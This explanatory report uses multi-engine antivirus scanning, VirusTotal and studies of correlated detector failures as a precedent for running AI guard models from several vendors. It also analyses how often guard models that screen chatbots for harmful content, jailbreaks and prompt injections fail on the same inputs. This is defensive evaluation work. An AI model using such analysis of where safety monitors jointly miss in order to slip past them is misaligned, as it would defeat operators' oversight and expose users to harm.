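# Multi-engine antivirus scanning as a precedent for using AI guard models from several vendors

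## How multi-engine antivirus scanning works, and what a stack of AI guard models is

Multi-engine antivirus scanning means passing one file to the detection engines of several antivirus companies and comparing or combining their results. It became a public service in 2004, when the Spanish security firm Hispasec launched VirusTotal, a website that does this for anyone who uploads a file. Google bought the site in 2012. Researchers have used its results to work out how much more malware (malicious software) several engines catch than one, and how often they all fail on the same file.

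Businesses that offer AI chatbots and agents to the public now face a similar purchasing decision. A guard model is a model or hosted service that classifies the prompts or responses of another AI system so that the operator can block the harmful ones. Several companies offer guard models, so a buyer has to decide whether to run two or three from different companies together. Multi-engine antivirus scanning has a long record that could serve as a precedent, but how good a precedent it is depends on how both technologies work.

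### One file and some seventy engines

Suppose a clerk receives an attachment that looks like an invoice but is actually a program. She uploads it to VirusTotal through her browser, though a script could also submit it through the site's programming interface. VirusTotal identifies the file by its hash, a string of characters computed from the file's exact contents. If someone has submitted the same file before, she can read the existing report immediately. Otherwise, VirusTotal scans the file with its engines. An engine is the part of an antivirus product that inspects a file and returns a verdict of malicious or benign.

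The number of engines has grown considerably. VirusTotal's Julio Canto told the security blogger Didier Stevens that the service ran 32 products, one after another, on a single Windows machine (Stevens, 2008). VirusTotal's *How it works* now gives a figure of over 70, which includes services that keep lists of bad web addresses. The 32 products could share a machine because they were command-line versions, programs that take a file and return an answer without installing anything that watches the computer in the background. They therefore had fewer features than the full products sold to customers. Stevens gives the example of McAfee, whose full product, unlike its command-line version, intercepted each script just before Windows executed it.

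The clerk gets back a table with one row per engine and, at the top, the fraction of engines that flagged the file. In the example in VirusTotal's *Reports*, that fraction is 44 out of 60. Engines that flag a file usually name the threat, such as "I-Worm.Allaple.gen", and different vendors often give the same file different names. "Undetected" means only that the engine found nothing. An engine that can't process the file type, or that exceeds VirusTotal's time limit, gives no verdict. The site also runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage, and records what it does there.

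A multi-engine scan is quick. In *A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes* (2014), Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues submitted 2,185 malicious files to as many as 46 engines over 135 days. An upload took a second or two and an analysis could finish within a minute, though they waited four hours before collecting the results, to be safe. They resubmitted the same files every day because verdicts change. Vendors update their engines constantly, so a file that three engines flag on Monday may be flagged by thirty on Friday, and an engine sometimes stops flagging a file it used to catch. Looking up a report does not start a new scan, so someone who only looks up a week-old report sees last week's verdicts.

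VirusTotal also shares submitted files with antivirus companies, a step the submitter doesn't see. The service began as an exchange in which users received a report and the companies received new samples to study. Under VirusTotal's *Historic Privacy Policy* (2022), if at least one engine flags a file, every partner whose engine missed it receives a copy. In its latest price list, VirusTotal (2025) offers these files as a free "feed of blindspots" to companies that contribute an engine. Security vendors that contribute nothing are excluded from its access tiers, in line with a policy that dates from 2016. Submitters who want to keep a file confidential can use a separate service, but according to VirusTotal's *Private Scanning*, the report then omits the antivirus partners' verdicts.

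### How an engine decides

Engines detect malware in three main ways, and lecture notes from Rutgers University give a plain account of each.

Signature detection is the oldest antivirus method. Analysts find a sequence of bytes that seems unique to a known malicious program and add it to a database, and the engine searches files for that sequence. False alarms are rare, so a match is strong evidence that a file is malicious. But somebody has to discover and analyse the program first, and attackers can re-encrypt or compress it to change its bytes without changing its behaviour.

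Heuristic detection looks for suspicious features rather than exact matches. The engine adds points for each feature it finds in a program, such as encrypted sections or calls to the system functions that read the keyboard, hide windows or open network connections, and flags the program if the total passes a cut-off. This can catch previously unseen malware, but it also flags some legitimate software, because many legitimate programs compress or encrypt their own code.

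Behavioural detection watches what a program does when it runs, either in a sandbox or on the user's machine. Ransomware has to encrypt files sooner or later, however well its code is disguised. Attackers can try to evade detection by making the program wait a few hours, or check whether it is in a sandbox and avoid doing anything malicious there.

Commercial products combine all of these. Microsoft lists well over a dozen components for its Defender Antivirus, some on the customer's computer and some in the cloud. They include heuristic rules, an emulator that unpacks disguised programs, behaviour monitoring and a range of machine-learning models, and a classifier that combines the output of several of them. Microsoft calls each component an engine, but here the word means whatever returns the vendor's single verdict. It is hard for outsiders to learn how much each component contributes,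 because vendors keep their code secret. In *AntiViruses under the Microscope*, Botacin, Domingues and colleagues (2022) traced and probed popular products on Windows, Linux and Android, and concluded that static checks, which examine a file without running it, still provide most of the detection.

### Three things people do with several engines

The clerk's use is the simplest. She reads the table for one doubtful attachment and decides for herself whether to open it, since the scan does not block the file.

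An organisation can instead run several engines in its own mail gateway or network, so that every incoming file passes through all of them and a fixed rule decides what gets through. The University of Michigan ran such a system, called CloudAV, and companies such as OPSWAT sell them to enterprises. VirusTotal's command-line versions are more representative of these systems than they may seem, because spam filters and web security products typically use those versions too, according to Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015). But the engines can still differ from those on VirusTotal. OPSWAT keeps customers' files on site, so it runs CrowdStrike's engine from a local database, without the cloud analysis behind some of that engine's detections on VirusTotal. One of the BitDefender engines on VirusTotal is not for sale, and the vendor told OPSWAT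 that it put the engine there to collect data.

The third use is research. Researchers need thousands of correctly labelled files to train or test a malware detector, and VirusTotal is the cheapest source of labels. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues surveyed 115 academic papers that use the service. Most of these papers call a file malicious once some minimum number of engines flag it. Malware that every engine misses is therefore labelled harmless, so the dataset can't show when all the engines fail together. To avoid this problem, Zhu and colleagues made their own malware. They used two commercial tools to disguise four known ransomware programs, producing 120 new files, and ran each one to confirm that it still did its damage.

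A stack of guard models is several detectors applied to the same traffic, with a rule that combines their verdicts into one decision. It resembles the mail gateway. Both check everything that comes through without a person reviewing the individual verdicts, and a wrong "malicious" verdict stops a real person's message from arriving. However, most of the published measurements come from VirusTotal, whose engines differ somewhat from the ones a gateway would run.

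An engine can perform better or worse on VirusTotal than in the vendor's own product. According to VirusTotal, vendors very often tune their engines for the site, with stronger heuristics or signatures still in testing, which would make them look better at catching malware than the product on sale. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, found the opposite for web addresses. They built imitation PayPal and tax-office login pages and submitted them both to VirusTotal and to the 18 vendors that had public scanners of their own. Eight of those vendors' own scanners flagged a page that the same vendor's engine on VirusTotal had just passed. The experiment tested phishing pages, not files, but it is a good reason to treat any single engine's score on VirusTotal as approximate.

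### What a guard model does

A guard model does for text roughly what an antivirus engine does for files. It takes a prompt or a response (some also take images) and returns a verdict that amounts to block or allow. Most are language models themselves, usually smaller than the one they protect, trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text sorted into categories such as violence, self-harm or weapons. Others specialise in detecting attacks on the main model. These include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's restrictions, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document for the model to read.

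The operator chooses where to place a guard model. A guard in front of the main model checks the user's prompt and can block it before the main model does any work, but a prompt that looks innocent can still draw out a harmful answer. A guard behind the main model checks the answer itself. This adds delay, because the guard must either wait for the full text or check it piece by piece as it appears. Many operators will want both. If an agent browses the web or opens files, the operator can also place a guard between the outside material and the model, since prompt injections enter there.

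In 2026, buyers can get AI guard models in two forms. Some companies publish the model itself, which buyers run on their own machines. Meta released its first Llama Guard in December 2023 and a fourth generation in April 2025. Llama Guard labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe and names the category of unsafe content. Google has published ShieldGemma, and IBM has published Granite Guardian. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from September 2025, adds a middle label, "controversial", for material on which reasonable policies differ. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, applies a policy written by the operator. Other companies offer hosted services to which buyers send text, such as OpenAI's moderation service, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Google Cloud's Model Armor.

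Some of these products return a label, others return a score for each category, and Microsoft's returns a severity level. Before a buyer can combine them, someone has to decide which results count as "block". Because the vendors use different lists of categories, this also means deciding what counts as harmful for the particular service.

### Misses, false alarms and two ways to combine verdicts

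A detector makes an error when it lets a harmful input through (a miss) or flags a harmless one (a false alarm). A joint miss occurs when every detector in a stack misses the same harmful input.

The simplest way to combine n detectors is the one-out-of-n rule, which blocks an input if at least one detector flags it. The threshold rule blocks an input only if at least t of the n detectors flag it, so the one-out-of-n rule is the case where t is 1. The example below applies three imaginary guard models, A, B and C, to five inputs.

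| Input | In truth | A | B | C | Block if at least one flags | Block if at least two flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | block | allow | allow | block | allow (miss) |
| 2 | harmful | allow | block | block | block | block |
| 3 | harmful | allow | allow | allow | allow (joint miss) | allow (joint miss) |
| 4 | harmless | allow | allow | block | block (false alarm) | allow |
| 5 | harmless | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow |

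Each model alone misses two of the three harmful inputs. Under the one-out-of-n rule, the stack misses only input 3 but raises a false alarm on input 4. Requiring two flags removes the false alarm but lets input 1 through.

Detector i misses a set of inputs Mᵢ and raises false alarms on a set Fᵢ. Under the one-out-of-n rule, the stack misses only the inputs that every detector misses, M₁ ∩ … ∩ Mₙ, and raises a false alarm wherever any detector does, F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ. Adding detectors can therefore only shrink the set of misses and enlarge the set of false alarms. Raising t, the number of detectors that must flag an input, can only add misses and remove false alarms.

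Model C caught input 2, but so did B, and C missed exactly what B missed. A buyer could drop C and avoid its false alarm without losing any protection. The value of a third detector depends much less on how well it performs alone than on whether it fails on different inputs from the first two.

### The argument from precedent

The case for buying guard models from several vendors, so far as it rests on antivirus, runs like this:

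1. Antivirus engines from different vendors miss different malware, so one engine often catches what another lets through.
2. Guard models resemble antivirus engines in the respects that make this so.
3. Therefore guard models from different vendors will cover one another's misses.

Premise 1 is a claim about measurements, and it can hold to different degrees. It holds strongly for two engines whose misses hardly overlap and weakly for two that share nine misses in ten. Premise 2 depends on why engines differ. Their makers might collect different samples, use different methods, or simply work independently, and the premise is true only if the same reason applies to guard models. The conclusion covers only misses, so a buyer could accept every step and still find that the stack blocks too many harmless prompts to be worth running.

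## What it means for detectors to fail independently

Two detectors fail independently if one is equally likely to miss a harmful input whether or not the other misses it. Suppose guard models A and B each miss 10% of harmful prompts. If they fail independently, B misses 10% of the harmful prompts that got past A, so together they let through 10% of 10%, or 1%. A buyer who expects a second vendor's model to cut misses tenfold is assuming independence, perhaps without realising it.

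### The joint miss rate of two detectors

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two detectors, and let ρ be their error correlation on harmful inputs. It is 0 if they miss independently, 1 if they miss exactly the same inputs, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. When both detectors judge the same input, their joint miss rate is exactly

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

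*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to language model safeguards. The first term is the joint miss rate under independence, and the second is the amount correlation adds. If both miss rates are 0.10, the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Error correlation ρ | Joint miss rate | Share of A's misses that B also misses |
|---|---|---|
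| −0.11 (the lowest possible here) | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the stack lets through more than five times as many harmful prompts as independence would predict. B still catches 45 of every 100 harmful prompts that A misses, which lowers the miss rate from 10% to 5.5%. In general, adding B to A lowers the miss rate by p₁ multiplied by the share of A's misses that B catches. B therefore helps whenever it catches anything that A misses, however strongly their errors correlate. It also adds a second subscription fee and more false alarms, which may outweigh the gain.

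The correlation figure can mislead when one detector is much better than the other. Suppose A still misses 10% but B misses only 2%. B has too few misses to match A's, so ρ can't rise above about 0.43. At that value, A misses everything B misses, so a buyer who already has B gains nothing by adding A. Someone who saw only the correlation of 0.43 might call it moderate, so joint miss rates are safer to compare.

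The formula also requires both detectors to classify the same input. It doesn't apply directly if one guard rewrites the prompt before the next one receives it, or if an attacker writes a separate prompt to defeat each guard.

### Why separately built detectors fail together

Decades ago, software engineers tried to make failures independent through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. They hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, since copies of a single program would all contain the same bugs. Cost limited its use, but language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with it again.

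*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why using separate teams is not enough to make programs fail independently. Its model describes programs that give wrong answers, but it applies equally well to detectors that miss harmful inputs.

Suppose we draw two detectors at random from a large pool of all the detectors that companies might build for some job, so that the first draw doesn't influence the second. Their development could hardly be more separate. Each harmful input has a difficulty θ, the probability that a detector drawn from the pool misses it. On any one input, the two detectors fail independently. If the input's difficulty is 0.3, each detector misses it with probability 0.3, and both miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

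But real traffic mixes easy inputs with hard ones. The joint miss rate over all of it is the average of θ²:

joint miss rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over harmful inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much their difficulty differs. (E[θ])² is the rate at which two detectors would both miss an input if they failed independently. Since variance is never negative, two detectors from the pool both miss an input more often than that on average, unless every input is equally hard.

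Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. The excess is small because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together.

Difficulty can vary much more than that among harmful prompts. Suppose 90% of them are plain requests of difficulty 0.02 and the other 10% use a disguise that gives them a difficulty of 0.82. The average detector misses 10%. Drawing more detectors from this pool, and blocking a prompt if any of them flags it, gives these joint miss rates:

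| Detectors in the stack | If misses were independent | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.4% |

If guard model A receives 1,000 harmful prompts, it misses 18 of the 900 plain ones and 82 of the 100 disguised ones. Because 82% of the prompts that A misses are disguised, B also misses about 68% of them, which is 6.8% of the original 1,000. This can happen even if the two companies have had no contact. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reasons the same way about two pumps in an emergency cooling system: if one fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail as well.

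The gap between the two columns is widest, as a ratio, for detectors that rarely miss. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small worked example in which a single program fails on 0.58% of its inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.37%, roughly 110 times as often. Multiplying miss rates is therefore most misleading when a buyer has chosen two excellent products.

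Figures for pairs don't determine how well a larger stack will do either. In a variant of the example, 6.6% of harmful prompts get past every detector in the pool and each remaining prompt has a difficulty of 0.036. The average miss rate is still 10% and two detectors still jointly miss 6.8%, but five detectors jointly miss 6.6%, up from 3.7%. For a related reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe a whole system, and used the full spread of difficulty instead.

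A low rate of joint failure does not show that detectors fail independently. In the model, independence depends on whether difficulty varies between inputs, not on how high it is. If every input had a difficulty of 0.3, there would be many joint misses, all due to chance. Detectors that handle nearly every input perfectly but struggle with a few rare ones would have very few joint misses and still be far from independent.

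The result is an average over the pairs one might draw. A particular pair can do better, and Eckhardt and Lee describe two detectors from an ordinary pool that never fail on the same input. A buyer considering two products should therefore test those two. The formula gives a reason to doubt independence before testing, but it can't predict how often both detectors will fail without a measure of difficulty, which requires running many separately built detectors on the same inputs. Antivirus is one of the few fields where this is possible. *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012) calculated the difficulty of 1,599 malicious files from the verdicts of 32 engines.

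### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first large experiment designed to test that assumption. Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would read radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million more cases and checked the results against a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

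Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the million cases. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, which chance can't plausibly explain. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

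The mistakes fit Eckhardt and Lee's account. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. Comparing notes with classmates is unlikely to explain the shared failures, because they involved programs from both universities, which are about 3,000 miles apart.

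The paper started a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise and not the real method. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process with rules for isolating the teams and explicit requirements for diversity. The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow much variety and the programs had been tested too little. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of faults was identical.

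In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 that independence depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs, not on how many identical faults they share. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different bugs, and many of theirs did. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for such coincident failures. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification had laid down the algorithms in detail, which left the teams less room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had since run a similar test on 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and had also rejected independence.

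Knight and Leveson have the stronger case, since their critics produced no test in which programs failed independently. But the programs they tested were short and mostly written by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson claimed the result only for the problem they had set. Extra versions still reduced failures in their experiment. On average, a single program failed on 0.07% of cases and a majority vote of three failed on 0.004%. These are only averages, though. Some of the possible three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, as Littlewood and colleagues warn, so the choice of detectors in a stack can matter more than their number.

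### When different methods find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee draw every detector from the same pool, which is a fair picture of companies that go about the job in much the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that must work differently, for example with different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own pool and its own difficulty for each input. Call these θ_A and θ_B. For one detector built by each method,

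joint miss rate = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. If it is zero, the average pair does as well as independence would predict, and if it is negative, the average pair does better.

Suppose 10% of the harmful prompts are hard for each method (difficulty 0.82) and the rest are easy (0.02). The share that two detectors both miss then depends on how many hard prompts the methods have in common. If the same 10% are hard for both methods, the detectors jointly miss 6.8%, as before. If only half of the hard prompts are the same, they miss 3.6%. If the overlap is what chance would produce, one hard prompt in ten, they miss 1%, exactly the rate under independence. If no prompt is hard for both, they miss less than 0.4%.

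An engine that used only signature detection and one that used only behavioural detection might come close to failing independently, since the tricks that defeat one often don't work on the other. Two real products would differ less, because commercial engines combine both methods.

Requiring different methods does not guarantee that failures will have low covariance. Two teams can use different programming languages and still make mistakes on the same piece of geometry. Littlewood describes doing better than independence as theoretically possible. A buyer can prefer products that use different methods, but only testing them on the same inputs will show whether they fail on different ones.

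### Agreement, disagreement and independence

Two detectors can agree on nearly every verdict and still each catch everything the other misses. Imagine 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. A and B each miss a different 10 of the harmful prompts, and neither raises a false alarm. They agree on 980 prompts, or 98%, and nothing harmful gets past both. Now imagine that C and D miss the same 10 harmful prompts and each wrongly flags a different 30 harmless ones. They agree on only 94%, yet those 10 harmful prompts get past both. Overall agreement depends mostly on how many inputs are easy to classify, and it mixes misses with false alarms. To judge protection, a buyer needs to know how often both detectors miss the same harmful input.

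Disagreement between detectors is weak evidence that they fail independently, even when only harmful inputs are counted. Two detectors that each miss 10% of harmful inputs will disagree on 18% of them if their misses are independent, and on 9% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A salesman offering the correlated pair could still show a customer hundreds of real examples of attacks that one product caught and the other missed. These would show that the second product adds something, but the pair would miss 5.5% of attacks, compared with 1% if the misses were independent. A single joint miss doesn't prove dependence either, because independent detectors sometimes fail together by chance. Knight and Leveson expected 126 joint failures from chance alone.

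"Independent" can also mean that developers worked separately. Littlewood and colleagues complain that engineers used to move from "independently developed" to "fails independently" as if one followed from the other. A vendor may truthfully say that it developed its guard model on its own, but this describes how the company worked, and Eckhardt and Lee's model already assumes independent development. Different vendors also don't necessarily use different methods. If companies train similar models on similar examples, those models may be more likely to fail on the same prompts. A single company could also sell two products that work quite differently.

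### Three sources of correlation

Detectors from different vendors can fail together because they share technology, because one copies another, or because some inputs are hard for everyone.

If two brands use the same engine with the same settings and updates, they miss the same inputs and their error correlation is 1, so the second brand costs more money but detects nothing extra. If each vendor adds its own components to a shared core, the correlation may be lower, but any detection that depends only on the core still fails in both products at once.

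Detectors that use different technology can still miss the same inputs if one copies the other's verdicts. Suppose vendor B flags everything vendor A flags, plus whatever its own analysis finds. B misses fewer inputs and looks better in a test, but A also misses every input that B still misses, and the copied detections add nothing to a stack that already contains A. Vendors' failures can also become more alike without copying if they all fix their products using the same list of failures. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off of this kind, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse.

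Eckhardt and Lee's formula leaves out shared technology and copying, since it assumes that detectors reach their verdicts on a given input independently. Both can push the joint miss rate above E[θ²]. A buyer may be able to avoid them by finding out which vendors supply technology to others and which ones monitor others' verdicts. Inputs that are hard for every detector remain a problem even when vendors don't share technology or copy each other, and adding another detector of the same kind does little to help.

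## What several antivirus engines caught that one missed

Researchers at City University London spent several years measuring how often one antivirus engine caught malicious files that another missed. *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009) tested pairs of engines on 1,599 malicious files. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) used the same data to study combinations of more than two engines.

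The files came from SGNET, a network of honeypots, which are computers set up only to be attacked. They imitated vulnerable servers, let attackers break in, and kept a copy of whatever program the attackers tried to install. Between February and August 2008 they collected 1,599 different working Windows programs. Since each had arrived through a break-in, the researchers could call it malicious without relying on any engine's verdict.

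SGNET sent each file to VirusTotal's 32 engines on the day it arrived and again every day for up to 30 days. The researchers counted each file on each day as a separate test, or file-day, for a maximum of 47,970 file-days per engine. Some scans failed, which left about 1.24 million verdicts across all the engines. Of these, 143,031 were misses.

### Pairs, triples and larger stacks

Six of the 32 engines missed between 23% and 98% of the malware. Bishop and colleagues dropped them, partly because no sensible administrator would buy them and partly because bad engines make any combination look like an improvement. Of the other 26, sixteen missed less than 1% of file-days. The best one, whose name the researchers withheld, missed only 0.027%, all involving a single file.

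Still, none of the 26 caught every file on every day. Under the one-out-of-n rule, many combinations did:

| Engines in the stack | Possible stacks | Stacks that missed nothing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 325 | 80 | 25% |
| 3 | 2,600 | 1,353 | 52% |
| 5 | 65,780 | 57,033 | 87% |
| 10 | 5,311,735 | 5,306,587 | 99.9% |
| 15 | 7,726,160 | 7,726,160 | 100% |

No file on any day got past more than 14 of the 26 engines, so every possible stack of 15 had a perfect record.

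In their 2012 report, Bishop and colleagues found that the average pair of engines missed about a tenth as much as the average single engine. The ratio stayed roughly the same as they removed the worst engines one at a time until 15 were left, and a second engine helped more among the best few.

A second engine reduced misses tenfold, but the reduction would have been larger if the engines' misses had been independent. The published ranges imply that the average miss rate of the 26 engines was at most 4.4%. With independent misses, a second engine would have missed at most about 4.4% of what the first one missed, a reduction of more than twentyfold. So the engines' errors were correlated, but a second engine was still well worth having on this malware.

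The gain varied greatly from pair to pair. Gashi and colleagues found 14 engines that each missed less than 0.6% of the malware, and 46 of the 91 pairs among those 14 missed nothing. Only 34 of the other 234 pairs among the 26 engines did. Of the 84 pairs that combined one of the 14 good engines with one of the six bad ones, 11 missed nothing, because the bad engine caught the few files that the good one missed. One of the pairs that missed nothing consisted of two free engines. In other pairs, the second engine didn't help because it missed everything the better one missed.

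### What the collection left out

Many of the 1,599 files were related. Some malware is polymorphic, meaning that it rewrites itself each time it spreads, so copies look like different files. Gashi and colleagues saw 1,054 of the files only once and thought most of these were polymorphic copies. Grouped by structure, the 1,054 files fell into 81 malware families. An engine might catch or miss dozens of them together, depending on whether its vendor had one good signature. Scanning each file for 30 days adds even less variety, because an engine that misses a file one day will often miss it the next. The 47,970 file-days therefore provide much less evidence than 47,970 independent tests would.

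The files also all came from attacks on servers that required no action by a user, so they would not include fake invoices sent by email or infected documents. The overlap between engines could be higher or lower for those kinds of malware.

VirusTotal also affected the results by sharing missed files with vendors, so each file the researchers uploaded helped the engines improve. Vendors get no such help with malware that an attacker writes for one target and never uploads, so joint misses are probably more common for that kind of malware than in the study.

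The most serious gap is that the researchers tested no harmless files. An engine that flagged everything would have had a perfect record, and a stack of 15 engines with no misses might block too much legitimate software to be usable. Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2012) explain in *Diversity with AntiVirus Products* that they could easily have put together a set of harmless files, but it would probably not have resembled the files that engines scan in normal use. They hoped to collect real files from a small business or a university campus, but first had to study the privacy problems this would raise.

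### The "hyper-exponential" curve

The share of stacks with at least one miss fell surprisingly fast as Bishop and colleagues added engines. They had expected an exponential decline, in which each extra engine cuts the share by the same factor. For n engines the share would then be pⁿ, where p is a constant. This fitted very badly. A formula with n squared in the exponent fitted well:

share of n-engine stacks with at least one miss ≈ p^(n²)

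In 2011 they wrote the exponent as n²/2 and called the curve "hyper-exponential". In 2012 they dropped the 2, which only changes the value of p, and called it an "exponential power law". The table compares their counts with this curve and with a simple exponential. The constants were chosen for this report to suit the data. A value of 0.868 makes the simple exponential match the result for pairs, and 0.93 gives the other curve a good overall fit.

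| Engines (n) | Stacks with at least one miss | Observed share | 0.868ⁿ | 0.93^(n²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 245 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 1,247 | 48% | 65% | 52% |
| 5 | 8,747 | 13% | 49% | 16% |
| 8 | 15,092 | 0.97% | 32% | 0.96% |
| 10 | 5,148 | 0.10% | 24% | 0.07% |
| 14 | 5 | 0.00005% | 14% | 0.00007% |

If the curve held for other data, a buyer could test pairs and triples of engines and predict how ten would do together. But Bishop and colleagues couldn't explain the curve. In 2011 they suspected a link to the central limit theorem, which describes how individual variations average out. In 2012 they tried a model that multiplied random failure rates together, but it matched the data only up to about ten engines.

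The curve shows the share of possible stacks that missed at least one malware file during the study. This is easy to mistake for a failure rate, which would be the share of malware that gets past a stack. A stack that missed one file on one day counts the same as one that missed hundreds of file-days. The curve also depends on how many malware files the researchers collected. With ten times as many, more stacks would have missed at least one, even if the engines were no worse.

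The millions of stacks can also make the results look more certain than they are. Bishop and colleagues found that 99.9999% of 14-engine stacks missed nothing, and they treat this as "99.9999% confidence" in a very low failure rate for this dataset. They then warn that many stacks are nearly identical, since two stacks of five can share four engines. All 9,657,700 stacks of 14 come from the same 26 engines, tested on the same 1,599 files.

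### A few joint failures are enough

A simpler explanation for the steep decline comes from a calculation that Bishop and colleagues did not make but that their table allows.

If 14 engines all miss the same file on the same day, any stack made up only of those engines will miss it too. That one joint failure causes a miss in 14 possible stacks of 13 engines, 91 stacks of 12, and 3,003 stacks of eight.

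The table has five failing stacks of 14. No file-day ever defeated 15 engines, so these must be five different groups of 14, each of which failed together at least once. If the groups had no smaller stacks in common, they would produce these totals:

| Engines in the stack | Failing stacks from five groups of 14 | Failing stacks observed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5 | 5 |
| 13 | 70 | 71 |
| 12 | 455 | 466 |
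| 10 | 5,005 | 5,148 |
| 8 | 15,015 | 15,092 |

The match is very close but not exact. The calculation accounts for 70 of the 71 failing stacks of 13, so the last one must come from another joint failure. The groups also share engines, so the calculation counts some smaller stacks more than once. At seven engines it gives 17,160 failing stacks, more than the 16,770 observed. But for stacks of eight or more, a handful of joint failures is enough to account for nearly all the failing stacks in the table. These joint failures were also rare. The published failure rates imply that 14 engines failed together on between about 10 and 110 file-days.

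This also explains why the curve bends downwards. A stack misses the file only if all its engines come from the group of 14. The first engine has a 14 in 26 chance (54%) of belonging to that group. If it does, the second has a 13 in 25 chance (52%). If every earlier engine belongs to the group, the chance falls to 29% for the tenth engine and 8% for the fourteenth, and a fifteenth has to come from outside. Each new engine therefore cuts the share of failing stacks by a larger proportion than the last one did, even though all 14 engines missed the same file.

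The curve is steep largely because the stacks come from a small pool in which 12 engines caught the file even on the worst file-day, so its steepness doesn't show that the engines failed independently. Simulations by Bishop and colleagues are compatible with this explanation. They suggested that differences between the engines' failure rates mattered more than dependence for the curve as a whole, but that dependence might matter more in the tail.

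### Files that the best engines also missed

In 2012 Bishop and colleagues calculated each file's difficulty, meaning the share of scans that missed it. They did this for all 32 engines, the best 26 and the best ten.

| Engines | Median difficulty | Difficulty that three-quarters of files did not exceed |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 10.6% | 14.0% |
| Best 26 | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Best 10 | 0% | 0% |

The ten best engines caught at least three-quarters of the files every time. But the hardest files had a difficulty above 50% whichever engines the researchers included, and some were about as hard for the best ten as for all 32. Choosing better engines removed most of the ordinary misses, but good engines still missed a few of the same files.

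But the engines did not all have trouble with the same files. Among the 160 hardest, Bishop and colleagues rarely found one that nearly every engine missed for the same length of time. Usually some engines caught a file at once, others took days and a few never did. So even among these files, a second engine could catch some that the first had missed.

### Better engines, fewer perfect pairs

The 2008 results could have been peculiar to that year's malware. Cukier, Gashi and colleagues repeated the study in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (2013), using 922 malicious files collected in August 2012 by honeypots at 1,136 internet addresses in France, Germany, Morocco and the United States. They sent the files to as many as 42 engines every day for up to 23 days, and again dropped the engines that missed more than 10%, which left 35.

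The best of these engines were even better than those of 2008. Five of them, including Kaspersky and Sophos, each missed just one file-day out of roughly 20,000. Yet perfect stacks were scarcer:

| | 2008 malware | 2012 malware |
|---|---|---|
| Engines compared | 26 | 35 |
| Pairs that missed nothing | 25% | under 12% |
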